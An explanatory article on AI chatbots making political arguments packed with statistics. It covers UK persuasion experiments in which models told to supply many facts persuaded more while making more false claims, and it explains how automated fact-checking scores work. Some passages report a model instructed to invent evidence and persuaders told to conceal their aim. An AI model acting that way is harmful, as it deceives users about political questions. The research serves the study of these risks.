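# AI-Generated Political Arguments Built on Many Statistics: Telling Accuracy from Persuasiveness

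## What a statistic-heavy argument is and what checking one involves

A statistic-heavy argument supports a political conclusion mainly with many factual claims, such as percentages, dates and study findings, usually with a source for each. People have argued this way for a long time, but language models, the text-generating AI systems behind chatbots, can now do it in seconds on almost any subject.

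The figures and sources in this example are all invented. Someone asks a chatbot whether their city should cap rents, and it says no, giving five reasons. Towns that capped rents lost 12% of their rental homes within five years (a 2021 university study). Building permits fell by 31% in the two years after one city passed its cap (the city's planning office). Landlords under a cap spent a quarter less on repairs (a national housing survey). Tenants with capped rents moved house 18% less often (the same survey). Finally, 64% of housing economists opposed caps (a 2023 poll).

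AI models can produce these claims almost instantly, but checking them is slow. To test the first one, a reader has to find the study, then work out which towns it covered, what it counted as a rental home and what happened in similar towns without a cap. At an optimistic ten minutes a claim, the whole answer takes 50 minutes to check, and a follow-up question brings five more claims. Skilled human debaters cannot keep up either. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI models and champion debaters did the same task. The debaters averaged 54 words a reply and took about 95 seconds to write each one, while the models averaged 294 words with a delay of less than a second.

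### How many people ask chatbots about politics

About half of US adults (49%) have used a chatbot, up from 33% in 2024, according to Pew Research Center figures in Guskin and Schreier (2026), *Americans are increasingly using AI bots*. Only 8% use one for election information, according to Van Green (2026), *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, which reports a Pew survey of 5,273 adults in mid-October 2026. That is still roughly 20 million people, and fact checks were among the main things they wanted. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) gives a higher figure, 15%, but its poll asked registered voters in May what they planned to do. Both numbers probably understate exposure to AI-written political arguments, because people may not think of reading the AI summary above Google results as asking a chatbot, and questions about policies such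 as rent caps aren't questions about an election.

Several groups audited chatbots' answers before the November 2026 US midterms, with quite different results. States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* (2026) reports factual errors in 8.2% of ChatGPT's responses and 6.9% of Google AI's in a first round of tests, and none in a second round in early 2026. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that in an October sample across seven platforms, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or wrong on some stated fact. The choice of platforms explains part of the gap, since Claude and Copilot, which the earlier audit left out, produced three quarters of the clear errors in the later one. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that when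 The Washington Post tested 3,000 AI-written voter guides, chatbots failed to find the congressional district for an exact address 48% of the time. Many of these questions have one official answer, such as a registration deadline, but there is no official answer against which to check an argument for or against rent caps.

### Persuasion by sheer number

Long before chatbots, debaters faced opponents who made more claims than they could answer. The anthropologist Eugenie Scott (1994), in *Debates and the Globetrotters*, named this the "Gish gallop", after the creationist Duane Gish. In the debates Scott describes, a creationist talks for 45 minutes or an hour, making one short claim after another, and the scientist has time to answer only a handful. Explaining why radiometric dating works takes far longer than the few seconds needed to say it doesn't, and the audience remembers the points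 that nobody answered.

In one of Scott's examples, the creationist cites a real source, the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, as saying that the fossil record does not support gradual evolution. Gould's point was about how fast evolution happens, but the creationist offers it as proof that evolution never happened. To rebut this, the opponent has to explain an error of logic to a lay audience, which is harder than correcting a wrong number.

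Scott was writing from long experience as a campaigner at these events and did not measure anything. The comparison with chatbots is also imperfect. Gish's opponents had to sit in silence, but a chatbot's user can stop at any line and question it. (Scott found creationists much easier to handle on radio and television because interrupting them was possible there.) The user still has to know which lines to question, and false claims are harder to spot if most of the chatbot's claims are true, as they may be. Scott heard mostly half-truths and plain errors.

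The psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo found in 1984 that people who were apparently relying on mental shortcuts agreed more with a message containing nine arguments than with one containing three. *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion* (Wood, Kallgren and Priesler, 1985) connects this result to a learned rule of thumb that a long message is probably a strong one. The quality of the arguments should matter little to such readers, because they are not reading carefully enough to tell a good argument from a poor one.

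*The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986) made this idea part of a general theory. A person using the "central route" weighs a message's arguments against what they already know. A person using the "peripheral route" relies on a simple cue, such as an attractive speaker, an expert source or the number of arguments. The central route requires both motivation and ability, and someone who lacks either will rely on cues. With statistics, people are more likely to lack the ability. A tenant may care a great deal about rents and still be unable to judge whether 12% is right. The theory also predicts that opinions formed from cues fade sooner and give way more easily to counterarguments.

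An earlier experiment had a different result. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, gave people either two or six arguments. Six arguments were more persuasive than two for people who expected to discuss the topic later, and so had a reason to think about it, but the number made no difference to those who did not. So extra arguments can also persuade attentive readers, presumably by giving them more reasons to agree.

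If readers merely count claims, false ones persuade as well as true ones. If they judge the strength of each claim, a weak one should make the argument less persuasive, but only when they can tell that it is weak, and an invented percentage looks exactly like a real one. Recent experiments have found that chatbots supplying more factual claims also shift opinions more, which fits either explanation.

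### Four questions about accuracy

People who call an argument "accurate" may have any of four things in mind, and each needs its own check:

1. Does the cited source exist?
2. Does the source contain the claim attached to it?
3. Is the figure true?
4. Do the figures support the conclusion?

The quickest check is whether the cited source exists, which usually takes a minute or two of searching for its title and authors. Language models sometimes produce references with a plausible journal, year and list of authors that match no publication. A working link is not enough to confirm that the source exists, since it may lead to a different document.

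Someone has to read the source to find out whether it contains the claim (the claim's *citation support*). Suppose the 2021 study of rent caps exists and did find a 12% fall, but only in buildings with fewer than five flats, in three towns. The chatbot's sentence about "towns that capped rents" goes well beyond what the study found. Mistakes like this are easy to miss because the title, the topic and even the number match.

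*Claim-level accuracy*, or whether the figure is true, is a further question. A chatbot can attach an invented reference to a correct number, or faithfully quote a real report that is out of date or wrong. A checker therefore has to look beyond the cited source for the best available evidence.

Accuracy scores also depend on whether they count whole answers or separate claims. Gardner counts whole answers, reporting that 5.1% contained at least one clear factual error. At the same accuracy per claim, an answer with more claims is more likely to contain an error. If nine claims in ten are true and the errors fall at random, an answer with five claims has a 59% chance of containing no error (0.9⁵), and an answer with 20 claims has a 12% chance.

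Now suppose that all five figures about rent caps are true and properly sourced. The conclusion may still not follow, and whether it does is a matter of *argument-level accuracy*. Building permits fell by 31% after the city passed its cap, but if they fell by 30% in neighbouring cities without one, the cap explains almost nothing. Tenants who move less often may feel stuck, or they may feel secure. The answer also leaves out how much money tenants saved, which is the first thing a supporter of caps would mention. A claim-by-claim check catches none of this. (Creating a false impression with true statements is known as *paltering*.)

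The same gap appeared in the midterm audits, which covered simpler material. In Gardner's October sample, 5.1% of answers had a clear error, and 10.9% had either a clear error or a misleading claim. The responses in which the States United Democracy Center found no factual errors were often incomplete.

Evidence can show whether caps reduce the supply of rental homes, but this last check can't settle whether the city should have a cap. That depends partly on how much weight to give today's tenants against people who will be looking for a home in ten years, which statistics can't determine.

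### How a persuasion experiment works

Measuring persuasion requires an experiment, and the one Hackenburg and colleagues designed is a good model. Participants first rate their agreement with a policy statement on a scale from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns each participant to talk with a persuader or to join a control group that chats with an AI about a neutral, non-political topic. Afterwards, everyone rates the statement again. The *persuasive effect* is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings, in percentage points.

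Suppose eight people rate the statement "The city should not cap rents", and four of them then talk to a chatbot that argues for it.

| Group | Ratings before | Average before | Ratings after | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talked to the persuading chatbot | 30, 40, 55, 75 | 50 | 45, 52, 60, 75 | 58 |
| Control group | 35, 45, 60, 60 | 50 | 38, 48, 60, 62 | 52 |

The first group rose by 8 points. But the control group rose by 2 without hearing any argument, perhaps because rating a statement twice makes people reconsider it. The average persuasive effect is therefore 58 minus 52, or 6 points. Individual changes varied widely, and in the first group one person moved by 15 points while another did not move at all.

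Random assignment makes the subtraction fair. If people chose for themselves whether to talk to the chatbot, those who chose it might already have been readier to change their minds. Chance spreads such differences across both groups, fairly evenly when the groups are large.

Four people are far too few. If ratings have a standard deviation (a measure of spread around the average) of 25 points, the margin of error on the difference between two groups of four is about plus or minus 35 points, much larger than an effect of 6. With 1,000 people in each group, it is about 2 points. Researchers usually report this margin as a 95% confidence interval. If they repeated the experiment many times, about 95 in 100 of these intervals would contain the true effect. They also adjust for each person's first rating, which narrows the interval further.

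The final rating does not measure whether the chatbot's claims were true, so researchers who want to compare persuasion with accuracy have to check the transcripts separately. Random assignment helps less with this comparison, because a participant who asks many questions may draw more claims out of the chatbot and may also be more open to persuasion. A link between the number of claims and the change in opinion therefore does not prove that the claims caused the change. A better test randomly assigns how the chatbot argues, for instance by instructing it to supply many facts in some conversations. Even then, the instruction may change the length and tone of the replies as well as the number of claims.

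## The UK experiments: more claims, more persuasion, lower accuracy

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, a paper in *Science* from December 2025, used random assignment of this kind on a very large scale. In three experiments with UK adults, they randomly varied how a chatbot argued, which language model was behind it and how much it knew about the person it was talking to. They then checked 466,769 factual claims from the conversations. On the whole, the chatbots that made more claims changed opinions more, and a larger share of their claims was false. (Kobi Hackenburg is also the first author of the 2026 comparison with champion debaters.)

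Most of the 19 models date from 2024 and early 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. The exact percentages may not hold for current chatbots.

### How the experiments worked

The experiments ran between December 2024 and May 2025. The participants were 42,357 people from Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. The usual figure of 76,977 participants is higher because it counts some people more than once, for joining several experiments.

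Each participant read a position on a British political question, for example that police should use live facial recognition in public, or that the government should lift the two-child cap on benefits. On three scales from 0 to 100, they rated whether they supported it, whether it was a bad idea and whether it would have good consequences. Their score was the average of the three ratings, with the second reversed. Most then talked with a model that argued for the position, while the control group mostly chatted about harmless topics such as dogs or e-books.

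The persuading model had instructions not to reveal its aim, although the consent form warned participants that they might talk to an AI. Conversations could last from two to ten turns. Participants could collect their fee after two, but on average they stayed for seven turns and nine minutes. The average persuasive effect was 9.4 points overall and 15.2 among people who had initially disagreed with the position.

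The experiments used 707 positions in total. GPT-4o wrote many of them, and the researchers removed those that were unclear or irrelevant. Hackenburg and colleagues call the set politically balanced, but in the second and third experiments 49% of the positions leaned towards Labour and 31% towards the Conservatives. The imbalance matters little when comparing ways of arguing, because participants were randomly assigned to them.

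The participants were not a representative sample of the UK. When Hackenburg and colleagues reweighted their analysis of model size to match the census on age, sex and education, the results hardly changed. But reweighting can't correct for the effect of being in a study. People who have signed up for a paid study may give a chatbot nine minutes of attention that they wouldn't give it otherwise, and the researchers say it is unclear how many people would choose to have such long political discussions.

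### A conversation against a single message

Some participants read one 200-word message from the AI instead of talking with it. In the first experiment, GPT-4o's message had an effect of 6.1 points, compared with 8.8 for a conversation with it. In the third, GPT-4.5's message had an effect of 6.9 points, and a conversation had an effect about 3.6 points larger.

A month after the first experiment, the researchers asked participants for their opinions again. The effect of the conversation had fallen to 3.2 points and that of the message to 3.0. So the conversation had lost nearly two thirds of its effect and the message only half, and the two were practically level. These later estimates have margins of error of about 1.0 and 1.5 points, so a modest lasting advantage for conversation is still possible. (A second set of GPT-4o conversations, with no message to compare them with, kept 3.8 of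 its original 9.0 points.)

The cause of the early advantage is also unclear. GPT-4o sent an average of about nine messages per conversation, so people who talked with it almost certainly read more than 200 words. They may have changed their minds because the chatbot answered their objections, or because they saw more arguments.

### Eight ways to persuade

In each conversation, the model followed one of eight instructions, chosen at random. The basic one told the model to be as persuasive as it could. Six others each described a particular technique, and the last let the model mix techniques. The table compares each with the basic instruction, averaged over all three experiments, and gives the number of claims per conversation in the third experiment.

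| Strategy | What the model had to do | Effect compared with the plain instruction (points) | Claims per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Supply facts, data and research findings | +2.29 | 21.8 |
| Mixed | Choose freely among the other techniques | +1.37 | 12.4 |
| Debate | Pile up varied arguments and rebut objections | +1.26 | 12.8 |
| Norms | Show that other people hold this view | +0.04 | 12.0 |
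| Plain | Be as persuasive as possible | 0 | 4.3 |
| Storytelling | Tell personal stories | −0.02 | 6.9 |
| Moral reframing | Tie the position to the person's own values | −0.78 | 2.1 |
| Deep canvassing | Ask and listen first, argue later | −1.53 | 2.4 |

The *information prompt* was the most persuasive, with an average effect of 10.60 points, 27% more than the plain instruction's 8.34. It contained instructions to lead with the most compelling evidence, cite specific studies and experts, and concentrate on facts the person was unlikely to know, but no instruction to make anything up.

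The information prompt came first in three of the four rounds of conversations. In the other, one of the first experiment's two rounds, the debate instruction beat it by 1.97 points to 1.41. A 2026 benchmark, however, found no general advantage for an information prompt.

Storytelling and deep canvassing may work better when people use them than when chatbots do. A chatbot has no personal experiences to share, and someone who knows they are talking to software may not feel listened to. Hackenburg and colleagues make a similar point, and limit their conclusion to these techniques as AI models used them. The models seem to have followed their instructions. When GPT-4o graded 1,000 conversations for signs of each technique, the technique the chatbot had been told to use scored highest every time, though no human checked the grades.

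### Personalization, model size and post-training

Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalizing arguments, a common worry about AI persuasion, added 0.43 points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64) across all the methods they tested. That is about a fifth of the gain from the information prompt. They gave some models the participant's first rating and written reasons for it, and in later experiments added details such as age, education, party and trust in AI. They also trained some models on this kind of personal information. Personalization may have had little left to add, because even a chatbot that starts out knowing nothing about someone can respond to whatever they type.

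Larger models were more persuasive when the researchers gave them all the same *post-training*, the further training that turns a text predictor into a conversational chatbot. Each tenfold increase in the computation used for the original training added 1.83 points to the persuasive effect. The smallest model, Qwen1.5-0.5B, had an effect of only 1.2 points, while Llama 3.1 405B reached 8.7.

The pattern disappeared among commercial models, whose developers had each done their own post-training. The March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, though the researchers assumed both were the same size. They estimated that a hundredfold increase in size would add only 3.19 points. The March version was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok-3, both probably much larger. Companies don't publish the sizes of these models or the details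 of their post-training, so outsiders can't tell which change made the newer GPT-4o more persuasive.

Hackenburg and colleagues also tried two kinds of post-training aimed directly at persuasion. Training models to imitate earlier successful conversations added only 0.26 points, which could easily be chance. The other method used a second model to predict how persuasive different replies would be, so that the chatbot could send the one predicted to be most persuasive. This added 2.32 points for open models, which anyone can download and modify, but an average of only 0.63 points for commercial models. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, went from 5.9 to 9.0 points, about level with the August GPT-4o.

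### How claims relate to persuasion

The information prompt produced more claims than any other instruction, which suggests that the claims persuaded participants. To examine this, the researchers had GPT-4o count the factual claims in every conversation, a number they call *information density*. Some participants draw out more claims than others, so comparing individual conversations could be misleading. The researchers therefore compared the eight randomly assigned instructions. For each instruction in each round, they calculated the average number of claims and the average final opinion, and fitted a line to those averages.

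Each extra claim in a conversation was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion (95% interval 0.23 to 0.38), or about 3 points for every ten extra claims.

This is an average, and some results are far from it. In the third experiment, the information prompt produced 17.5 more claims than the plain instruction. At 0.30 points per claim, that should have added more than 5 points, but the actual gain was 2.8. Perhaps each further claim adds less once a conversation contains a dozen.

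The norms instruction fits even worse, because in the same experiment it produced nearly three times as many claims as the plain instruction but was slightly less persuasive. It produced almost as many claims as the debate instruction, yet people who heard the debate arguments ended up 2 points more in favour. If people merely counted claims, as the theory of mental shortcuts suggests they sometimes do, the two instructions should have worked about equally well. Evidence about a policy seems to persuade better than evidence that other people like it.

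Hackenburg and colleagues also analyzed all the combinations of model, post-training, instruction and personalization together. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the explainable variation in persuasive effect between these combinations, and for 75% among commercial models. These percentages describe differences between types of chatbot, so they don't show how much the number of claims explains why one person changed their mind and another didn't.

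Counting claims takes some judgement, so the researchers repeated the analysis using how strongly participants agreed that they had learned a lot. Across the eight instructions, this measure correlated more closely with persuasion (0.90) than the number of claims did (0.77). But people who have just changed their minds may be more willing to say they learned something, so the feeling of learning could be a result of persuasion as well as a cause.

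These results don't prove that the number of claims made the AI more persuasive. The information prompt also told the model to sound authoritative, explain things clearly and deal with misconceptions, any of which could persuade people on its own. The 2026 experiment with champion debaters approached the question differently by slowing the AI down.

### More claims, more errors

A second AI model with web access scored each claim from 0 to 100, and any claim above 50 counted as accurate. By that standard, 81% of all claims were accurate.

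Accuracy fell under the information prompt, which required the models to supply a lot of information. The table covers the third experiment. Each cell gives the average under the seven other prompts, followed by the result under the information prompt.

| Model | Claims per conversation | Accurate claims | Persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 2.9 → 10.9 | 90% → 84% | 8.5 → 10.4 |
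| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 9.4 → 27.8 | 78% → 62% | 11.8 → 15.4 |
| GPT-4.5 | 8.3 → 22.3 | 82% → 72% | 10.5 → 15.5 |
| Grok-3 | 13.0 → 35.3 | 73% → 45% | 9.0 → 11.8 |

With the information prompt, all four models made more claims, persuaded people more and were less accurate. The March GPT-4o's accuracy dropped from 78% to 62%. Multiplying the average number of claims by the average error rate gives about 2 false claims per conversation with the other prompts and 10 or 11 with the information prompt.

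Accuracy probably falls as claims are added because well-known facts run out. A model asked for three facts about rent caps can use the three that appear most often in its training data. If it has to produce 25, preferably ones the reader has never heard, it must draw on obscure material that it reproduces less reliably. The researchers did not test this explanation.

More persuasive models were not always less accurate, although they tend to be, according to the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs*. Grok-3 with the information prompt made the most claims and got more than half of them wrong, yet it was less persuasive than GPT-4.5 or the March GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 was about as persuasive as the March GPT-4o but ten percentage points more accurate. Among models with identical post-training, larger ones were more persuasive and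 more accurate, and accuracy was about 5 percentage points higher with a tenfold increase in size.

The trade-off is clearer in other comparisons between versions of the same or nearly the same model. The March GPT-4o was more persuasive than the August version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. Choosing replies for their predicted persuasiveness lowered the open models' accuracy by 2.2 points, but training them to imitate successful conversations raised it by 4.9 points, with no clear change in persuasion.

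GPT-4.5 was surprisingly inaccurate in the second experiment. Only 70% of its claims were accurate, compared with 83% for GPT-3.5, a model more than two years older, and 71% for the small Llama 3.1 8B. With the information prompt, GPT-4.5's accuracy fell to 56%. In the third experiment, run a few weeks later on the same set of issues, it was 81% accurate.

The same August version of GPT-4o also scored 9 percentage points higher in the third experiment than in the second. Something other than the models probably changed, perhaps the checking or the conversations. Comparisons within one experiment, such as the one in which GPT-4.5 scored worse than GPT-3.5, are therefore safer than comparisons between experiments.

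### The most persuasive combination

Hackenburg and colleagues estimated how persuasive and how inaccurate a chatbot would be if someone combined the methods that worked. They used a statistical model to predict which combinations of language model, instruction, post-training and personalization would persuade best, and picked out the 500 conversations with the highest predictions. The average persuasive effect in those conversations was 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 in the average condition. Among people who had disagreed at the start, it was 26.1 points, compared with 15.2.

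These conversations contained 22.5 claims on average, of which 30.0% were inaccurate. (The July 2025 preprint gave 22.1 claims and 29.7%.) The average conversation had 5.6 claims, of which 16.0% were inaccurate.

| | Claims | Inaccurate | False claims | True claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average conversation | 5.6 | 16.0% | 5.6 × 0.160 = 0.9 | 4.7 |
| Most persuasive combination | 22.5 | 30.0% | 22.5 × 0.300 = 6.8 | 15.7 |

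A participant in one of the most persuasive conversations saw about 6.8 false claims, compared with 0.9 in the average conversation. There were more than three times as many true claims and between seven and eight times as many false ones. These counts are approximate because multiplying two averages ignores differences between conversations. The 16.0% is lower than the 19% of all claims that were inaccurate, probably because it weights every conversation equally, however many claims it contains. Using 19% would put the average conversation at 1.1 false claims, still far below 6.8.

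### Whether the false claims did the persuading

The most persuasive chatbots made the most false claims, but the false claims may not have been what persuaded people. Pushing a chatbot to produce many claims could make it more persuasive and, separately, less accurate. The researchers tested this in two ways.

In the second experiment, the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to invent evidence whenever an invention would persuade better than the truth. This version talked with 1,840 participants, and nearly as many talked with the same model under the ordinary information prompt. The effect of the version told to invent evidence was 0.73 points lower, a difference small enough to be chance (95% interval from 1.74 lower to 0.28 higher), so the experiment gave no evidence that falsehood made the model more persuasive.

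But the instruction to invent made little difference to accuracy. About 73% of the inventing version's claims were accurate, against 75% for the ordinary one, a gap of 2.5 percentage points before rounding. Information-prompt conversations in that experiment had about nine claims each, so the gap amounts to roughly a quarter of an extra false claim per conversation. Even if each false claim were a point more persuasive than a true one, the total gain would have been about a quarter of a point, too small for the experiment to detect. The result shows that ordering this model to deceive did not help it persuade, but is much weaker evidence about whether false claims persuade better than true ones.

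The other test used the conditions in all three experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues predicted the average change in opinion in each condition from the total number of claims and the number of inaccurate ones. Holding the total constant is like comparing two chatbots that each make 20 claims, one with four false claims and the other with eight. If false claims were more persuasive than accurate ones, the second chatbot should change opinions more.

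None of the experiments showed any sign of this. In the third, replacing one true claim with a false one was associated with 0.30 points less persuasion (95% interval 0.08 to 0.51). An extra true claim was associated with a gain of 0.31 points. Taken literally, these estimates imply a gain of only 0.01 points for an extra false claim.

The regression can't isolate the effect of false claims on persuasion, because nobody randomly assigned how accurate a chatbot was, and a model that gets facts wrong may also argue badly in other ways. In one round of the first experiment, each false claim in place of a true one was associated with 3.45 points less persuasion, which is implausibly large. That round included very small models such as Qwen1.5-0.5B, which got most of its facts wrong and probably failed to persuade people for other reasons too.

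Both tests are consistent with errors being a by-product, and neither supports the idea that chatbots persuade *because* they say false things. But the tests could miss cases where a single false claim changes someone's mind. For example, a chatbot might invent a 40% fall in rental homes when the true figure is 4%, and persuade someone the true figure would not have persuaded. Such a case would barely change an average over 707 issues and hundreds of thousands of claims.

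It is also unclear how much less persuasive a chatbot would be without its false claims. The most persuasive combination would lose about 6.8 of its 22.5 claims. If each claim adds 0.30 points, whether true or false, its 15.9-point effect would fall by about 2 points. If false claims add nothing, as the regression for the third experiment suggests, the effect would stay almost the same. To find out, researchers would need to vary accuracy while keeping the number of claims the same.

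## How AI arguments are fact-checked by machine, and how far to trust the scores

The accuracy percentages in the UK experiments come from a *fact-checking pipeline*, software that extracts factual claims from a text, searches for evidence on each and scores its accuracy. Checking all 466,769 claims by hand, at ten minutes each, would take one person more than 40 years of full-time work. Hackenburg and colleagues compared a sample of the pipeline's scores with those of two professional fact-checkers and found that they agreed well, but the real share of false claims could still be quite different from the 19% they reported.

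### One paragraph, step by step

Suppose a chatbot writes this about Norbridge, a made-up city with made-up figures:

> Norbridge capped rents in 2019. By 2023 it had lost 12% of its rental homes, and building permits fell by 31%. In the city's own survey, 46% of tenants said they had given up looking for a new flat. Most housing economists oppose caps, and it is easy to see why.

A language model first extracts the claims. It should leave out "it is easy to see why", which is an opinion, and split the second sentence, which makes two claims. That leaves five claims. In the UK study, GPT-4o did this, with instructions to skip anything obvious or extremely well known.

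Next, each claim has to make sense on its own, because the checker sees it without the rest of the paragraph. For example, "It had lost 12%" becomes "Norbridge lost 12% of its rental homes between 2019 and 2023". Under the UK instructions, GPT-4o had to keep the place, period, source and any qualification, and avoid phrases like "the proposal" or "your area".

A second model then searches the web and gives each claim a score from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate). Hackenburg and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o with web search, which also had to cite its sources and explain each score briefly. For claims that mentioned the UK, it had to make sure it was checking them against the UK and not the US. For Norbridge, the results might look like this:

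| Claim | What the search finds | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Norbridge capped rents in 2019 | The city's rent law, dated 2019 | 98 |
| Norbridge lost 12% of its rental homes between 2019 and 2023 | 50,000 rental homes in 2019 and 44,000 in 2023 | 90 |
| Building permits in Norbridge fell by 31% between 2019 and 2023 | 2,000 permits in 2019 and 1,700 in 2023, a fall of 15% | 20 |
| In a city survey, 46% of tenants said they had given up looking for a new flat | 46% said they had "paused" their search | 45 |
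| Most housing economists oppose rent caps | One poll, in which 64% opposed them | 70 |

The pipeline partly caused the score of 20. The chatbot never gave a period for the fall in permits, but the model that rewrote the claim added "between 2019 and 2023". If the city issued only 1,380 permits in 2020, permits did fall 31% in the first year, and the added dates turned a vague statement into a false one.

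Finally, the software combines the scores. Three of the five claims (60%) score above 50, the UK study's cut-off, and pass.

### What the cut-off and the splitting change

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) uses a different cutoff, counting a claim as false only if it scored below 40. One in five Norbridge claims is false by that rule, while two in five are inaccurate by the UK rule, which also counts the survey claim, with its score of 45. An "inaccurate" rate from one study and a "false" rate from the other are therefore not comparable, even if the scores behind them are equally good.

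Splitting sentences into separate claims matters about as much. If the extraction step doesn't split the sentence about homes and permits, the checker has to give one score to a statement that is half right. It might give a middling score, such as 55, or treat the whole claim as wrong because one half is, and give it 30.

| Treatment of the second sentence | Scores | Above 50 | Below 40 | Average score |
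|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split in two | 98, 90, 20, 45, 70 | 3 of 5 (60%) | 1 of 5 (20%) | 65 |
| Whole, lenient score | 98, 55, 45, 70 | 3 of 4 (75%) | 0 of 4 (0%) | 67 |
| Whole, strict score | 98, 30, 45, 70 | 2 of 4 (50%) | 1 of 4 (25%) | 61 |

The same unchanged paragraph is rated 50%, 60% or 75% accurate. The average score varies much less, which is one reason to report it as well. In the UK study the average was 77 out of 100, and the main findings were the same whichever measure the researchers used. But an average is harder to interpret, because a text in which every claim is slightly off can get the same average as one that mixes true claims with invented ones.

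Easy claims can also inflate a chatbot's accuracy score. If the pipeline had extracted "Norbridge is a city" and "a rent cap limits what landlords can charge", five claims out of seven would pass, or 71%. Costello and colleagues filtered out such claims. GPT-5 mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, extracted about 35 claims per conversation and sorted them into six categories. The researchers kept only specific, checkable claims on the topic, between 12 and 13 per conversation, and set aside generalities, inferences, value judgements and truisms. If three of 12 concrete claims are false, the error rate is 25%, but adding 23 true platitudes would lower it to 9%.

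### FActScore and SAFE

Splitting a text into very small claims became common with FActScore, which Sewon Min and colleagues published in 2023. They had language models write short biographies, broke each one into "atomic facts" that held a single piece of information, and calculated the share that Wikipedia supported, which was 58% for ChatGPT. An automatic version came within two percentage points of the human result on the overall score, but it can still misjudge individual facts, because rejecting some true ones and accepting some false ones can cancel out.

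Wikipedia is a workable source for checking biographies but has little information on last year's building permits. SAFE, introduced by Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google in 2024, rewrote each fact so that it made sense alone, then checked it with Google Search, where it could send several queries about the same fact. Its ratings matched those of paid human raters on 72% of roughly 16,000 facts. The researchers examined 100 of the disagreements themselves and judged SAFE correct in 76. The human raters were therefore also an imperfect standard, which is a difficulty in the UK study too.

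### The comparison with professional fact-checkers

Hackenburg and colleagues hired two professional fact-checkers to count the claims in each of 198 chatbot messages and score their accuracy from 0 to 100. The researchers averaged the two fact-checkers' results and compared them with the machine's. The correlation was 0.87 for the number of claims (95% interval 0.84 to 0.90) and 0.84 for accuracy (0.79 to 0.88). A correlation of 1 means two sets of scores rise and fall together in a perfectly straight line, and 0 means they have no such relationship.

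The two professionals agreed with each other less than their average agreed with the machine. Their accuracy scores correlated at 0.67 and their claim counts at 0.78. The machine's counts correlated at 0.93 with one professional's and only 0.69 with the other's, so even professionals differ on what counts as a claim. Their disagreement also limits how high the machine's correlation could go. If their errors were unrelated, a perfect checker's accuracy scores would correlate with their average at about 0.90, not far above the machine's 0.84.

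However, the way the researchers chose the messages makes the result look better than it would for ordinary messages. They spread the sample evenly, from 0 to 10 claims and from 0 to 100 in accuracy. Ordinary messages are much more alike, with 0.7 claims on average and mostly high scores. Messages are easier to rank correctly when some are nearly all true and others nearly all false. If ordinary scores were half as spread out and the checker's mistakes stayed the same size, a correlation of 0.84 would fall to about 0.61. An even spread is a sensible way to test a checker on bad messages as well as good ones, but the resulting correlation doesn't describe how well it performs on ordinary messages.

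All 198 messages also came from one model, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Nobody compared machine and human scores for messages from Grok-3 or the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, which were much less accurate. The comparison used each message's average score, which can hide mistakes about single claims. If a message contains one true and one false claim and the machine swaps their scores, its average still matches the human average.

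### Why a high correlation can hide a wrong error rate

A checker that is always 15 points too harsh still has a perfect correlation with the right scores. Here it is on six claims:

| | Claim 1 | Claim 2 | Claim 3 | Claim 4 | Claim 5 | Claim 6 | Inaccurate (50 or less) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right score | 100 | 90 | 80 | 60 | 55 | 30 | 1 of 6 (17%) |
| Harsh checker | 85 | 75 | 65 | 45 | 40 | 15 | 3 of 6 (50%) |

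The checker's scores put the claims in the right order and the right distance apart, so the correlation is 1. But every score is too low by the same amount, which pushes two accurate claims below the cut-off. The checker therefore marks three claims as inaccurate when only one is. A checker that is too lenient would hide errors in the same way.

So the UK correlations are good evidence that messages with low scores are less accurate than messages with high ones, at least for GPT-4o, but weak evidence that the overall share of inaccurate claims is 19% rather than 12% or 25%. To test the 19% figure, researchers need to know how often the checker passes false claims and how often it flags true ones, and they can't get either rate from a correlation.

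### Correcting the error rate

With those two rates, the correction is short. Let *p* be the real share of false claims. Suppose the checker catches 80% of false claims and wrongly flags 10% of true ones. (Both values are assumptions, since nobody has published them for the UK checker.) The flagged claims are a mixture of the two kinds:

0.19 = 0.80 × *p* + 0.10 × (1 − *p*)

Solving for *p* gives:

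*p* = (0.19 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.09 / 0.70 ≈ 0.13

The real error rate would be about 13%, a third lower than the reported 19%. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it makes mistakes. For 1,000 claims, the numbers work out like this:

| | Flagged as false | Passed as true | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really false | 103 | 26 | 129 |
| Really true | 87 | 784 | 871 |
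| Total | 190 | 810 | 1,000 |

Almost half of the flagged claims (87 of 190) are true. True claims are so much more common than false ones that wrongly flagging a small share of them produces nearly as many flags as the false claims do. A flag from such a checker is a good reason to look at a claim more closely before calling it false.

The corrected rate depends heavily on the assumptions, especially on how often the checker flags true claims:

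| False claims caught | True claims wrongly flagged | Real error rate if 19% are flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | 24% |
| 80% | 5% | 19% |
| 80% | 10% | 13% |
| 80% | 15% | 6% |
| 60% | 5% | 25% |

In the second row, the two kinds of mistake cancel out, so the reported figure is right by chance. If the checker wrongly flagged more than 19% of true claims, the formula would give a negative error rate, so at least one of the assumed values would have to be wrong.

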